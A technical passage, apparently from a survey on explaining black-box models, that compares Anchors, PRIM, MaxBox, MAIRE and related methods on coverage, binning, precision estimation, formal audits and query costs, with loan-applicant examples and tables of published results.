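Allowing 5% of points to disagree raises the maximum coverage from 25.0% to 35.3%, a relative increase of 41%. The gain is so large because, when both edges move out from 50 by a small distance, the box grows in proportion to that distance, but the rejected triangle grows with its square.

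The same change of target has little effect on the rectangular region, where a box with a precision of 0.95 can cover at most 40.3 ÷ 0.95 = 42.4%, only 5% more than the best pure box. So no fixed correction can make coverage at different precision targets comparable, because the correction needed depends on the shape of the boundary, which is unknown for a black-box model.

The stopping rule alone can change a box's coverage. In one run started from the largest local box, PRIM passes a precision of 0.95 after 12 peels, when the box covers 34.6%. After seven more peels it reaches a precision of 1, and the box covers 24.2%. A comparison that stopped one method at 0.95 and another at 1 could therefore find a difference of ten percentage points even if the algorithms were identical. Anchors usually aims for 0.95, while the local versions of PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE aim for 1.

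Thresholds at the quartiles happen to be ideal for a pure box on this boundary, because one of them is exactly 50, but the greedy search will normally miss that box. The single-feature conditions with the highest precision are "income above 75" and "debt at most 25", at 0.875, compared with 0.75 for the two conditions at 50. Once the search has chosen "income above 75", it cannot return to an income limit of 50, because it never removes a condition. The widest anchor it can then reach adds "debt at most 75" and covers 18.75%.

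An instance can be close to the boundary and still lie in a large pure box. Ribeiro and colleagues explain over-specific anchors partly by predictions near the boundary, but an applicant with an income of 51 and a debt of 49 is almost on the diagonal and lies in the box that covers 25%. An applicant with an income of 95 and a debt of 90 is farther from the boundary, but the largest pure box around this applicant covers only 9%, because the approval region is narrow there. A narrow anchor can therefore result from the shape of the region around x', badly placed cut points or a greedy choice, and the rule alone does not show which.

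Another way to get more coverage is to change what must stay constant inside the box. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) adapts anchor boxes to continuous features and searches for the largest region in which a local surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, is correct. On the diagonal boundary, a linear surrogate that compares income with debt agrees with the model everywhere, so its box could cover 100% of applicants. Dandl and colleagues suggest using their own searches in a similar way, with the surrogate's error in place of the prediction and a target interval from 0 to the largest error the user accepts. The reader then has to understand a linear formula as well as a box, but the box no longer has to approximate a slanted boundary with horizontal and vertical edges.

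### Choosing the bins

Quantile bins ignore the model. They put an equal share of the data in each bin, whether or not predictions change at the cut points. Delaunay and colleagues tested whether Anchors improves when the cut points depend on the model's predictions. They compared five methods:

- quartiles
- deciles
- an entropy method, already available for Anchors, which looks for cuts that separate the predicted classes
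- k-means clustering, which groups similar values without using predictions
- MDLP, which also separates predicted classes but adds a cut only if it simplifies the description of the data enough to justify the extra interval

The tests used three artificial datasets and two real ones (Titanic passenger records and the Adult income data), with four types of model on each. The researchers explained 10,000 instances from each artificial dataset and 100 from each real one, with a required precision of 0.95.

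They scored each anchor with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and normalised coverage. Normalised coverage is coverage divided by the share of all points that receive the same prediction as x'. In the rectangular example, the model approves 40.3% of applicants and the best pure box covers all of them, so its normalised coverage and F1 score are both 1. The anchor from quartile thresholds scores 0.77, and the one from own quartile bins scores 0.27.

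| Dataset | Quartiles | Deciles | Entropy | k-means | MDLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Circles | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Moons | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Titanic | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Adult | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.96 |

MDLP had the best average rank for every type of model and did far better on the circles and Titanic data. It also produced shorter rules. For example, anchors on the Titanic data averaged 2.6 conditions with MDLP and 3.5 with quartiles. But quartiles did slightly better on the moons data and were best on Adult for all four models. On Adult, MDLP scored about 0.96 for logistic regression and the neural network, but about 0.66 for the support vector machine and the random forest.

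Deciles scored below quartiles on all five datasets. This fits the earlier example, in which adding cut points allowed a wider rule but also created more narrow rules that a precision-based search could choose. Delaunay and colleagues offer a related explanation, that fewer intervals lead to less specific conditions.

The twenty tests amount to something closer to five comparisons, because outside Adult the scores are identical to two decimal places for all four models. Delaunay and colleagues attribute the matching scores on the artificial data to the models behaving alike, but the scores also match on the Titanic data. These F1 scores can't be compared directly with the coverage figures that Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2018. An F1 score of 0.98 requires an anchor to cover nearly all points with the same prediction, whereas the 2018 coverage on Adult was 8% to 11%. Delaunay and colleagues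 define coverage on points generated around x', which may explain much of the difference.

The two invented models show why cuts based on predictions can help. In the model with the rectangular region, the approval rate jumps from 0 to 62% at an income of 35 and falls from 65% to 0 at a debt of 62. With enough data, MDLP would place its cuts at these two values, which give the largest pure box. In the model with the diagonal boundary, approval rises steadily with income. The single cut that best separates the classes is at an income of 50, and it also allows the largest pure box.

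However, entropy and MDLP both choose cuts one feature at a time. If the model approved applicants only when income and debt were both above 50 or both below it, it would approve half of the applicants at every level of income and at every level of debt. Neither feature alone would then give a reason to cut at 50, although a box needs edges there. Cuts chosen for the whole dataset can also miss a change that occurs only near x'. An alternative is to widen a finished anchor until precision begins to fall, much as in the repair step of Dandl and colleagues.

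It is less clear how much binning reduces coverage on real data. Sharma and colleagues found that sets of MAIRE explanations covered more of the Adult, Abalone and German credit data than sets of anchors or LIME explanations at the same precision threshold. But they compared the methods on binned data and ran only MAIRE on the original values. MAIRE's advantage over Anchors therefore cannot come from its freedom to place edges between cut points, and the comparison does not show how much coverage Anchors loses to binning.

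### Categorical features

For a categorical feature, which has no thresholds, an Anchors rule either requires the category of x' or allows every category. PRIM peels and pastes categories one at a time, so its box can keep any subset that includes the category of x'.

For example, the box for the 22-year-old loan applicant contains 96 combinations of categories. An anchor that stayed within this box would have to exclude highly skilled jobs and checking accounts with little money, which leaves 24 combinations. The loss in coverage depends on how common the excluded categories are. If most customers have little in their checking accounts, the loss could be much more than three quarters.

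Tic-tac-toe provides an example in which the best rule consists entirely of subsets. One dataset in Dandl and colleagues' benchmark contains final positions, with a categorical feature for each of the nine squares that takes the value "x", "o" or "blank". The model predicts whether x has won. If none of the three squares on one diagonal contains an x, x cannot have won, because every row, every column and the other diagonal include one of these squares. A box can express this by allowing "o" or "blank" in each of the three squares. If all three values are equally likely and the squares are independent, the box covers (2/3)³ = 29.6% of positions. An anchor on the same squares has to fix each one at its actual value and covers (1/3)³ = 3.7%.

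Encoding the data differently can partly remove this limitation. If a feature's categories have a natural order, such as little, moderate and rich, a user can number them and treat the feature as numeric. Anchors can then use the condition "at most moderate" if a cut point separates moderate from rich. A user can split unordered categories into separate 0/1 columns, so that "unskilled = 0" means any job except unskilled. But if Anchors treats these columns as independent features, it can change "unskilled" to 0 in a sampled row and leave the other job columns at 0. The model then receives an applicant with no job category, and its prediction for that row has little meaning.

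A box can keep any subset of a feature's categories, but PRIM examines only the few subsets that it reaches by removing or adding one category at a time. A feature with 20 categories has 524,288 subsets that include the category of x'. In Dandl and colleagues' pseudocode, pasting adds a category if the enlarged box contains no disagreeing point. A rare category may have no evaluated points in the added region, in which case it always passes this test. The box can then list the category as safe even though the search never queried the model on it there.

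## How precision is estimated and how far it can be trusted

A reported precision is an estimate from a limited number of points. Anchors draws new rows that satisfy each candidate rule and accepts a rule only if a lower confidence bound on its precision is high enough. PRIM computes precision on the same points that it used to choose the edges of the box, so its estimate tends to be too high. MaxBox and MAIRE have the same problem. Both kinds of estimate also depend on the distribution the points come from.

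### What a run of agreeing points supports

Suppose that n independent draws from a box all agree with x'. If the true precision is q, the probability of such a run is qⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of q that makes this probability exactly 5%:

qⁿ = 0.05, so q = 0.05^(1/n)

A box with a lower precision than this would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

| Draws, all agreeing | 95% lower bound on precision |
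|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

The bound is roughly 1 − 3/n for large n. It never reaches 1, so no finite number of queries can prove that a box is free of disagreement.

Certifying a precision of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence takes 59 draws if all of them agree, 93 if one disagrees and 124 if two do. A test that allows no disagreements is simple, but it rejects many good boxes. With 59 draws, a box with a true precision of 0.98 fails about 70% of the time.

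*MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up Anchors by reusing earlier rules, keeps the required precision τ separate from the probability of error δ, as the original method does. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the required precision as 1 − δ, so a reader of both papers could confuse the two quantities.

### Why the search needs a stricter bound

When all n draws agree, the KL bound in Anchors gives the same result as the simple formula. The observed share is 1 and kl(1, q) = ln(1/q), so the lower bound is e^(−β/n), which equals 0.05^(1/n) when β = ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

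During the search, β is much larger. With 15 candidates and δ = 0.1 it is about 14, so 59 agreeing draws support a precision of only 0.79, and certifying 0.95 would take 273. The reason is that the bounds have to hold for all candidates at once. Suppose that 15 candidates each have a true precision just below 0.95. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 59 draws, but the chance that at least one does is 53%. The search also recomputes its bounds whenever new rows arrive, which creates more opportunities for a lucky run. In Seldon's code for Alibi, the formula for K candidates in round t is

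β = L + ln L, where L = ln(405.5 × K × t^1.1 ÷ δ)

The constant 405.5 comes from the original proof for KL-LUCB.

Alibi applies this strict bound only when it chooses between candidates. At the default beam width, it checks whether the chosen rule is precise enough using β = ln(1/δ), or about 2.3. This value doesn't account for the number of candidates, even though the precision estimate includes the rows used to select the rule. The estimate also includes rows drawn for shorter rules if they meet the new condition. Anchors is therefore subject to some of the selection effect that makes PRIM's figures optimistic.

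The default test is also lenient because the lower bound only has to exceed 0.90. A rule passes with 133 agreeing rows out of 140, which is a precision of 0.95. An Alibi user who sees a precision of 0.95 has evidence that the true value is above 0.90, but not that it is above 0.95.

### Boxes judged on the points that shaped them

The local version of PRIM always reports a precision of 1 because it keeps peeling until every evaluated point in the box agrees. If the final box holds 20 points, even the lower bound of 0.86 is too high, since it is valid only for a box chosen before looking at the points.

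Suppose that each point has an 80% chance of agreeing with x', wherever it lies. A box with 20 points then has a 1.2% chance (0.8^20) of containing only points that agree. A search that can choose among 200 separate boxes of this size has a 90% chance of finding at least one such box, even though its true precision is still 0.8. A local search has fewer independent chances because its boxes all contain x' and therefore overlap, but it also chooses its cuts to remove disagreeing points.

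The effect can be extreme when there are many features. Havasi and colleagues considered the obvious approach of sampling many points and running MaxBox on them once. They report that in high dimensions the resulting box almost always has a precision close to 0 under uniform sampling, because it expands into the gaps between the evaluated points.

The remedy is to test the box on new points drawn after the search has finished. The bound 0.05^(1/n) then holds however the search chose the box, because the new points did not influence the choice. In the example with scattered disagreements, the box that only looks pure would pass a test on 59 new points about twice in a million attempts. The repair step of Dandl and colleagues also draws new points but uses them to move the box's edges, so a repaired box still needs a separate test.

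If a box fails its test, the user will probably want to shrink it and test again, and repeated tests give a bad box several chances to pass. Havasi and colleagues handle this by adding the disagreeing points to the search data, finding a new box and testing it on fresh points with a smaller permitted error. The error allowed in test number i is

δᵢ = δ ÷ (3.4 × i × ln²(i + 1))

These errors add up to δ however many tests are needed. The number of draws that must all agree is ln δᵢ ÷ ln ρ, rounded up, where ρ is the required precision. With ρ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the first test takes about 510 draws and the hundredth about 1,340. The boxes that passed usually had a measured precision of around 0.9999, far above the requirement, because a box with precision close to 0.99 rarely passes.

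A user can also test a box on real held-out rows, but a narrow box contains few of them. If a box covers 0.5% of the data, the user needs about 11,800 held-out rows to get 59 inside it.

### One rule, four precisions

More draws reduce the error that comes from sampling, but they do not make the sampling distribution appropriate. Suppose a bank's model predicts low risk only for homeowners with at least 20 years of employment, and high risk for everyone else. The bank has 100 past applicants:

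- 30 are 25 or younger, and all of them rent and have worked for less than 20 years
- 10 are older, rent and have worked for less than 20 years
- 60 are older, own their homes and have worked for at least 20 years

The model predicts high risk for a 22-year-old who rents, and the rule "age at most 25" is a candidate explanation for that prediction. The uniform distribution covers employment from 0 to 40 years and housing of either "own" or "rent".

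| Source of the points | Precision of "age at most 25" |
|---|---|
| Real applicants who meet the rule | 1.00 |
| A young age written into a random row, with the rest of the row kept together | 0.40 |
| A young age, with every other column drawn independently | 0.64 |
| Every feature drawn uniformly | 0.75 |

All four figures are correct and free of sampling error. If the required precision is 0.95, the rule meets it on real applicants and nowhere else.

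The real rows are the right test for a loan officer who wants to predict the model's output for the next young applicant, but they don't reveal that the model ignores age. The altered rows do, because they include impossible applicants, such as 22-year-olds with 30 years of employment, and the model's predictions for them show that a long career and a home matter. Anchors fills in the rest of the row as a whole, so it would reject "age at most 25". It could instead return "housing = rent", which has a precision of 1 under all four distributions and covers more applicants.

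Unrealistic rows are less useful when the model behaves erratically on them. A model with no training data on 22-year-olds with 30 years of work experience may make arbitrary predictions for them, and a search may add conditions only to exclude such cases, which never occur. Drawing columns independently makes this worse because it breaks every correlation between them. Using training rows avoids the problem but can leave parts of a box empty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that realistic distributions are still hard to find in some domains.

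The distribution can also change after a model goes into use. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split the Adult census data into two populations with different shares of high earners. They measured consistency, the probability that two rows with the same explanation also have the same prediction. Anchors scored highest in one population, at 0.934, while SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a share of the prediction, scored highest in the other, at 0.885. The ranking of explanation methods therefore depended on the population, and Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking explanations on the population that the model will serve.

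### Formal audits of anchors

Formal methods can check a rule against every possible row instead of a sample. They need a logical description of the model, which a user with only query access does not have, but researchers can apply them to models they trained themselves.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured the precision of anchors by counting rows. They trained small binarized neural networks, in which weights and activations are either −1 or 1, on the adult, lending and recidivism data from the 2018 experiments. They translated each network, an anchor and the set of allowed rows into a Boolean formula, then used a program to estimate how many rows satisfy the anchor and how many of those receive the same prediction as x'. The second count divided by the first is the anchor's precision when every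 combination of feature values has equal weight.

One study computed anchors for 300 randomly chosen inputs from each dataset, with a required precision of 0.95, and checked their precision with an approximate counting program. The precision estimates from Anchors averaged over 0.99. The program's figures differed from these estimates by an average of 0.13 on lending, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on adult, which implies average precisions of roughly 0.86, 0.74 and 0.65. The program's formal guarantee is loose, but its typical error in earlier studies was only about 4%.

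Bad luck in sampling cannot explain gaps this large. A rule with a true precision of 0.65 under Anchors' own distribution would agree on 59 draws in a row about once in 100 billion attempts. Most of the difference must come from the change of distribution, since Anchors fills in rows from real data and the audit weighted all combinations equally. Consistent with this, the gaps fell to 0.08 on lending, 0.21 on recidivism and 0.20 on adult when the researchers counted only rows that differ from x' in at most half of the features outside the anchor. The remaining gaps mean that even fairly similar rows often received a different prediction.

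Narodytska and colleagues note that ordinary random sampling would have worked just as well for the unrestricted comparison. A user of a black-box model can therefore repeat that part of the audit by drawing rows uniformly within an anchor and querying the model on them.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied a stricter test, checking whether any possible row satisfies an anchor but receives a different prediction. They trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and computed an anchor for every unique row (778 to 5,579 per dataset). For each anchor, a logic solver either found a counterexample or proved that none exists. When it found one, their tool changed the anchor as little as it could to make it hold for every possible row.

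| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Average conditions, anchor | Average conditions, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (criminal defendants) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (credit) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

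The comparison with LIME is not quite even, because LIME needs the number of features set in advance and the researchers set it to the length of a rule known to be valid. The last two columns are more informative. On lending, anchors are nearly as long as rules that always hold. On german, a rule that always holds needs about four times as many conditions as an anchor, and an explanation with nine conditions is hard to read and covers few cases.

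Some counterexamples to anchors are ordinary cases. In a dataset of animals, the anchor for a pit viper predicted "reptile" for any animal that has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The corrected rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

### What a precision of 95% promises

A natural reply to these audits is that a precision of 95% allows exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the prediction is "(almost) always the same" where an anchor applies. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) likewise describes an anchor as a statement of probabilistic sufficiency. A rule with a precision of 0.999 can still have a counterexample, which may be an impossible row such as a female husband. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves find it unsurprising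 that most local explanations fail when tested on the entire input space.

This reply is convincing against the search for single counterexamples but weaker against the counting study, which measured precision itself and found averages well below 0.95. The defence against that study has to be that Anchors' 95% guarantee holds only under its own sampling distribution. That is true, but a printed rule doesn't show the distribution, and a reader who sees "IF housing = rent THEN high risk" could easily apply it to any applicant who rents.

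In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of points that the prediction for x' doesn't already rule out. They prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can isolate any finite set of points in tiny leaves and give them any labels, while the rest of the box keeps the overall precision at exactly the stated value. The result also holds for any finite number of anchors that don't overlap. An anchor becomes informative if its precision is exactly 1, or if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited.

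The theorem concerns conclusions that hold with certainty. A reader who knows that 95% of the cases in a box receive the same prediction can still guess that prediction for the next case in the box from the same distribution and expect to be right 95% of the time. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions for future work. However, if nothing limits the model's complexity, only a perfect anchor lets users of a black-box model conclude anything with certainty about other cases, and no finite number of queries can establish that an anchor is perfect.

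### Raising the threshold

A user who wants more reliable rules can raise the threshold τ. Dasgupta and colleagues studied the effect on the Adult data with gradient-boosted trees. As expected, raising τ increased sufficiency, their term for the average precision of anchors on rows from the population of interest.

One of their examples shows the cost. The explained instance is a 38-year-old farm worker whose predicted income is at most $50,000.

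| Measure | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows that meet the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, rows with the same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Precision on test rows | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rows for which Anchors returns this same rule | 2,364 | 53 |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The stricter threshold raised precision by about three percentage points and cut coverage by 77%. The search required a precision of only 0.5 for the looser rule, which reached 0.95, so the threshold is a poor guide to an individual rule's precision. The stricter rule also includes an upper limit on "fnlwgt", a census weight that reflects how many people a record represents. This condition may help predict the model's output, but it doesn't help the farm worker understand the decision.

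Consistency was perfect for both rules, so it did not distinguish between them. Consistency also becomes harder to measure as the threshold rises, because more rows have a unique explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample is enough to distinguish an explainer with perfect consistency and sufficiency from one that scores 0.5 on both.

*ReasonX* (2026) found the same trade-off over 100 test instances. Requiring higher precision gave anchors with lower coverage and more conditions. The tool introduced in the paper derives rules from a decision tree fitted to the model. Its coverage instead increased with the required confidence, and its rules had higher precision and coverage than anchors on average. However, the tool may return no rule when the tree is not confident enough about an instance, whereas Anchors always returned one. Part of the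 tool's advantage may come from leaving out the difficult cases.

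## How many queries each method makes

Anchors queries the model throughout its search, while PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE can make all their queries before the search begins. A longer search therefore takes more queries with Anchors, but only more computing time with the other three.

### The cost of one anchor

Every row that Anchors draws costs one query. If round r has c_r candidate rules and the search draws an average of n_r rows for each, a search of k rounds makes

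queries = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c_k n_k + v

Here v is the number of extra rows that the search draws to check whether the best rule is precise enough.

With four bins per numeric feature, the 22-year-old loan applicant has 15 possible conditions. A greedy search that ends with three conditions tests 15 + 14 + 13 = 42 candidates. At an average of 100 rows each, it makes 4,200 queries before the extra checks. A beam search of width 10 tests 95 different pairs of conditions in the second round and up to 130 rules in the third, for a total of up to 240 candidates and 24,000 queries.

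Finer bins also add candidates. With 20 bins and one-sided thresholds, each numeric feature has 19 conditions instead of three, so this applicant has 63 conditions. The greedy search for three conditions then tests 186 candidates, more than four times as many as with the coarser bins. Finer bins can make a wider box possible, but testing the extra candidates takes more queries.

### Candidates with nearly equal precision

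The number of rows queried per candidate varies widely around the average of 100, because KL-LUCB uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. The table shows roughly how many rows each of two candidates needs before the search can choose between them, when the leader has an observed precision of 0.90, the tolerance ε is 0.1 and β stays at 14.

| Rival's observed precision | Rows per candidate |
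|---|---|
| 0.60 | 130 |
| 0.75 | 260 |
| 0.85 | 540 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 |

An exact tie requires the most queries, even though either choice would be equally precise. Raising ε to 0.15, Alibi's default, reduces the number for a tie to about 450.

Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, derived a general bound on the expected number of draws, which bandit researchers call the sample complexity. For candidates with true precisions p₁ to p_K, it grows at most in proportion to

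H × ln(H/δ), where H = Σ 1 ÷ max( d*(p_a, c), ε²/2 )

The sum runs over all candidates a. Here c is the value between the precisions of the best and second-best candidates that minimizes H. The function d* is the Chernoff information, which measures how easily samples can distinguish two probabilities. Its value d*(p, c) equals kl(z, p), where z is the point between p and c at which kl(z, p) = kl(z, c).

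Each candidate adds a term to H, and the term is large if the candidate's precision is close to c. When the gap between the two is small, the Chernoff information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a candidate with half the gap needs about four times as many draws. The tolerance ε limits each term to at most 2/ε², which is 200 for ε = 0.1 and 89 for ε = 0.15. The error probability δ matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

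With a beam, c lies between the last rule the search keeps and the first it drops. Choosing the best 10 of 15 conditions can therefore take many queries even when one condition is clearly the best, because the tenth and eleventh may be almost equal.

Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan also compared this kind of adaptive sampling with "racing", which samples all remaining candidates equally and eliminates the losers. They found strong evidence in favour of adaptive sampling. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) describes the guarantees of existing methods like theirs as suboptimal, partly because of how they depend on the number of candidates.

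*MAnchors* gives a simpler estimate of the average number of queries needed to find an anchor. For a rule with k conditions on data with n features, this number is proportional to k × n log(n) × log(n/τ). The paper bases its estimate for each round on *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014). The formula shows how the number of queries grows with the number of features, but it has no term for the gaps between candidates, so it cannot explain why one row takes far more queries than another with an equally long rule.

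### Rules close to the threshold

After choosing a rule, Anchors may need many more rows to decide whether the rule's precision is above τ. Under the strict test that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, with τ = 0.95 and β = ln(1/0.05), or about 3, a rule with an observed precision of 0.99 needs about 120 rows. At 0.97 it needs about 610, at 0.96 about 2,700 and at 0.955 about 11,000. If the true precision is exactly 0.95, the search may continue until it reaches a sample limit.

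The rows from the selection stage count towards these totals, so v can be zero for an easy rule. Even a rule with no disagreements needs at least 59 draws at this confidence level.

Alibi's more lenient test needs far fewer queries. It accepts a rule with an observed precision of 0.96 once the lower bound exceeds 0.90, which takes about 90 rows at its default δ of 0.1. The strict test would take about 2,000 rows at the same δ. Alibi needs fewer rows because its guarantee is weaker, not because its search is more efficient.

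### One query per point for PRIM

PRIM needs one query for each point it uses. A point's prediction does not depend on the box, so every candidate slice can reuse it. If the largest local box contains 200 points, labeling them takes 200 queries, whether the search makes five peels or 50.

MaxBox and MAIRE also need no new predictions, even though MaxBox may examine an enormous number of boxes and MAIRE may take thousands of gradient steps. A slow search therefore uses more time on the user's computer but doesn't add to the bill from a remote service.

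PRIM also needs little computing time. Arzamasov and Böhm (2021), in *REDS*, show that for N points with M numeric features the time is at most proportional to

M × N × (log N + 1/α)

The first term comes from sorting each feature's values once. The second comes from the peels, each of which examines only the points still in the box, so together they take at most as much work as 1/α passes through the full table. With a peeling fraction α of 0.05, that is about 20 full passes, even if there are more than 50 peels.

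### Queries that are easy to overlook

The count of one query per point leaves out the one-feature scan that finds the largest local box. With 100 grid values per numeric feature, scanning the loan customer's age, amount and duration takes up to 300 queries. Her six categorical features have 12 other categories in total, which add 12 queries. The scan usually makes fewer than 312 queries because it stops in each direction once the prediction leaves the target interval.

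Dandl and colleagues write that the three adapted searches query the model only once for each point in the dataset they use, so the published counts appear to leave out the scan. This omission can matter when the training set is small, because the scan may then need more queries than labeling the points does.

Sampling new points in the largest local box also adds one query per point. Dandl and colleagues tested this with twice as many new points as there were rows in the training data. For a bank with 1,000 past applications, that would be 2,000 queries per explanation.

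The optional repair step can take far more queries than the search, because it samples 100 new points in every slice at the faces of the box. A box around the loan customer can have up to 18 slices, two for each numeric feature and one for each category other than her own. Each round of peeling therefore takes up to 1,800 new queries. In the benchmark by Dandl and colleagues, the repair added about 57,000 queries on average. A PRIM box with repair can therefore need many more queries than an anchor without it.

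### Explaining one row or a thousand

A bank that explains every decision can reuse the same model queries for PRIM across many customers. It queries the model once on each past application and stores the predictions. For each new explanation, it labels the past applications by checking whether their stored predictions fall in that customer's target interval. The bank should store the predictions rather than the 0/1 labels, because the same prediction can fall inside one customer's interval and outside another's.

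Standard Anchors runs a new search for every row it explains. The table compares how many queries the two approaches make when a bank explains one or all of its 1,000 past applications. It assumes a greedy search for three-condition anchors with 100 rows per candidate, a scan of 312 queries, and no repair.

| Method | Queries for one row | Queries for 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4,200 | 4.2 million |
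| PRIM, new points for each row, with scan | 2,312 | 2.3 million |
| PRIM, stored predictions, with scan | up to 1,312 | 313,000 |
| PRIM, stored predictions, no scan | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once the predictions are stored, almost all the queries come from the scan. A user could skip it and start every search from the full range of the data, but the finished box might then include values that are enough on their own to change the customer's prediction. The scan would have excluded those values.

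Explanations that use the same stored predictions can all miss a change in the model's predictions in a region with no past applicants. Sampling new points around each customer reduces this risk, but it brings back most of the queries that the stored predictions avoided.

Much of the repeated work in Anchors is unnecessary. A version of Anchors for tables could store the model's predictions for the altered rows that test "housing = rent" and reuse them for the next customer who rents. Only the comparison with f(x') would change. MAnchors stores rules instead of predictions.

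### Reusing earlier anchors

MAnchors stores each row it has explained, along with an intermediate rule that has a precision of at least 0.8, which is less than an anchor needs. These rules are short and cover many cases, so they are more likely than finished anchors to be useful for another row.

For a new row, the method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar row in memory. If it is not similar enough, run the standard search and store the intermediate rule.
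2. Otherwise, take the stored rule and replace each condition with one that the new row meets.
3. Draw a few rows to identify conditions that contribute little, and remove them.
4. Continue the normal Anchors search from this rule until the precision reaches 0.95.

The saving comes from skipping the early rounds, in which the search would compare every condition. Looking up a similar row takes milliseconds and needs no queries.

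The second step is questionable for tables. The pseudocode matches a stored value with the numerically closest value in the new row, across all features. Taken literally, a condition on an age of 40 could become a condition on working 40 hours a week. The third step should remove some bad matches, but any that remain make the final rule longer and narrower.

The tests on tabular data explained 1,600 rows of the Adult income data for each of three models.

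| Model | Seconds per row, Anchors | Seconds per row, MAnchors | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |

For the random forest, explaining all 1,600 rows would take about 1.8 hours instead of 3.8. For the other two models, the method saves about a tenth of a second per row, which matters little unless each query costs money. The largest gain was for a large language model that classified the sentiment of texts, where the method drew 87% fewer samples and ran 8.74 times faster.

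These savings make the explanations somewhat worse. The researchers chose the settings so that, on average, coverage changed by less than 10% and rule length by less than 25%. They show the results for the Adult data only in plots, without exact figures. On the sentiment task, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. The rule for a customer can also depend on which rows the method explained earlier, so a bank would have to save the memory as well to reproduce an explanation.

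The paper sets the error probability δ to 0.6 in these tests and describes this as the default for Anchors, but Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05 and Alibi's default is 0.1. Under the paper's definition, a δ of 0.6 requires only a 40% probability that a rule reaches the required precision. Ten agreeing draws would then be enough to accept a rule at τ = 0.95, instead of the 59 needed at δ = 0.05. Both methods ran with the same δ, so the comparison between them is fair. At a lower δ, however, MAnchors could save a smaller percentage of queries, because the final check, which it cannot skip, would take up more of them.

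Describing a whole model with anchors takes even more queries, because it involves explaining many rows before selecting a few rules. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld proposed a faster way to combine anchors in 2024. According to MAnchors, their framework tunes the search's internal parameters, filters the candidates, lowers the precision requirement and skips some inputs. These shortcuts can be reasonable for an overview of a model, but they do not help a customer who needs one decision explained.

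### Letting a substitute model label the points

PRIM's labels are cheap when the black box is a small classifier, but some simulations take hours or days per run. REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) reduces the number of runs by training a substitute model that can label points almost for free:

1. Run the simulation on a few hundred input rows.
2. Train a substitute, such as a random forest, on the results.
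3. Draw many new rows from the same distribution. The experiments with PRIM used 100,000.
4. Label the new rows with the substitute.
5. Run PRIM on the new rows alone.

The statistical argument for REDS concerns the share μ of positive points in each slice. PRIM's estimate from n simulated points is correct on average, but its mean squared error is μ(1 − μ)/n. The substitute can label thousands of points in the same slice, so this sampling error almost disappears. Bias takes its place, because the substitute's share m may differ from μ. REDS has the smaller error in a slice if

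average of (m − μ)² < μ(1 − μ) ÷ n

The average is over the datasets that could have been used for training. REDS should find better boxes if the inequality holds for most slices. The inequality becomes easier to satisfy as peeling continues, because n shrinks with the box while the substitute can still label many points.

In the 2019 preprint of this work, Arzamasov tested the argument on an artificial model with five inputs and 400 labelled points. In one slice, about 8% of points were truly positive, and PRIM had about 20 points from which to estimate this share. PRIM's typical error was 0.06, while REDS, which used a random forest to label 100,000 new points, had a typical error of 0.014. REDS had the smaller error for nine of the ten slices that PRIM could remove first.

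A substitute model that returns probabilities can help even without more data, because a probability contains more information than a 0/1 label. In a simulation of an electricity grid, PRIM found better boxes from 200 points with predicted probabilities than from 400 points with simulated outcomes.

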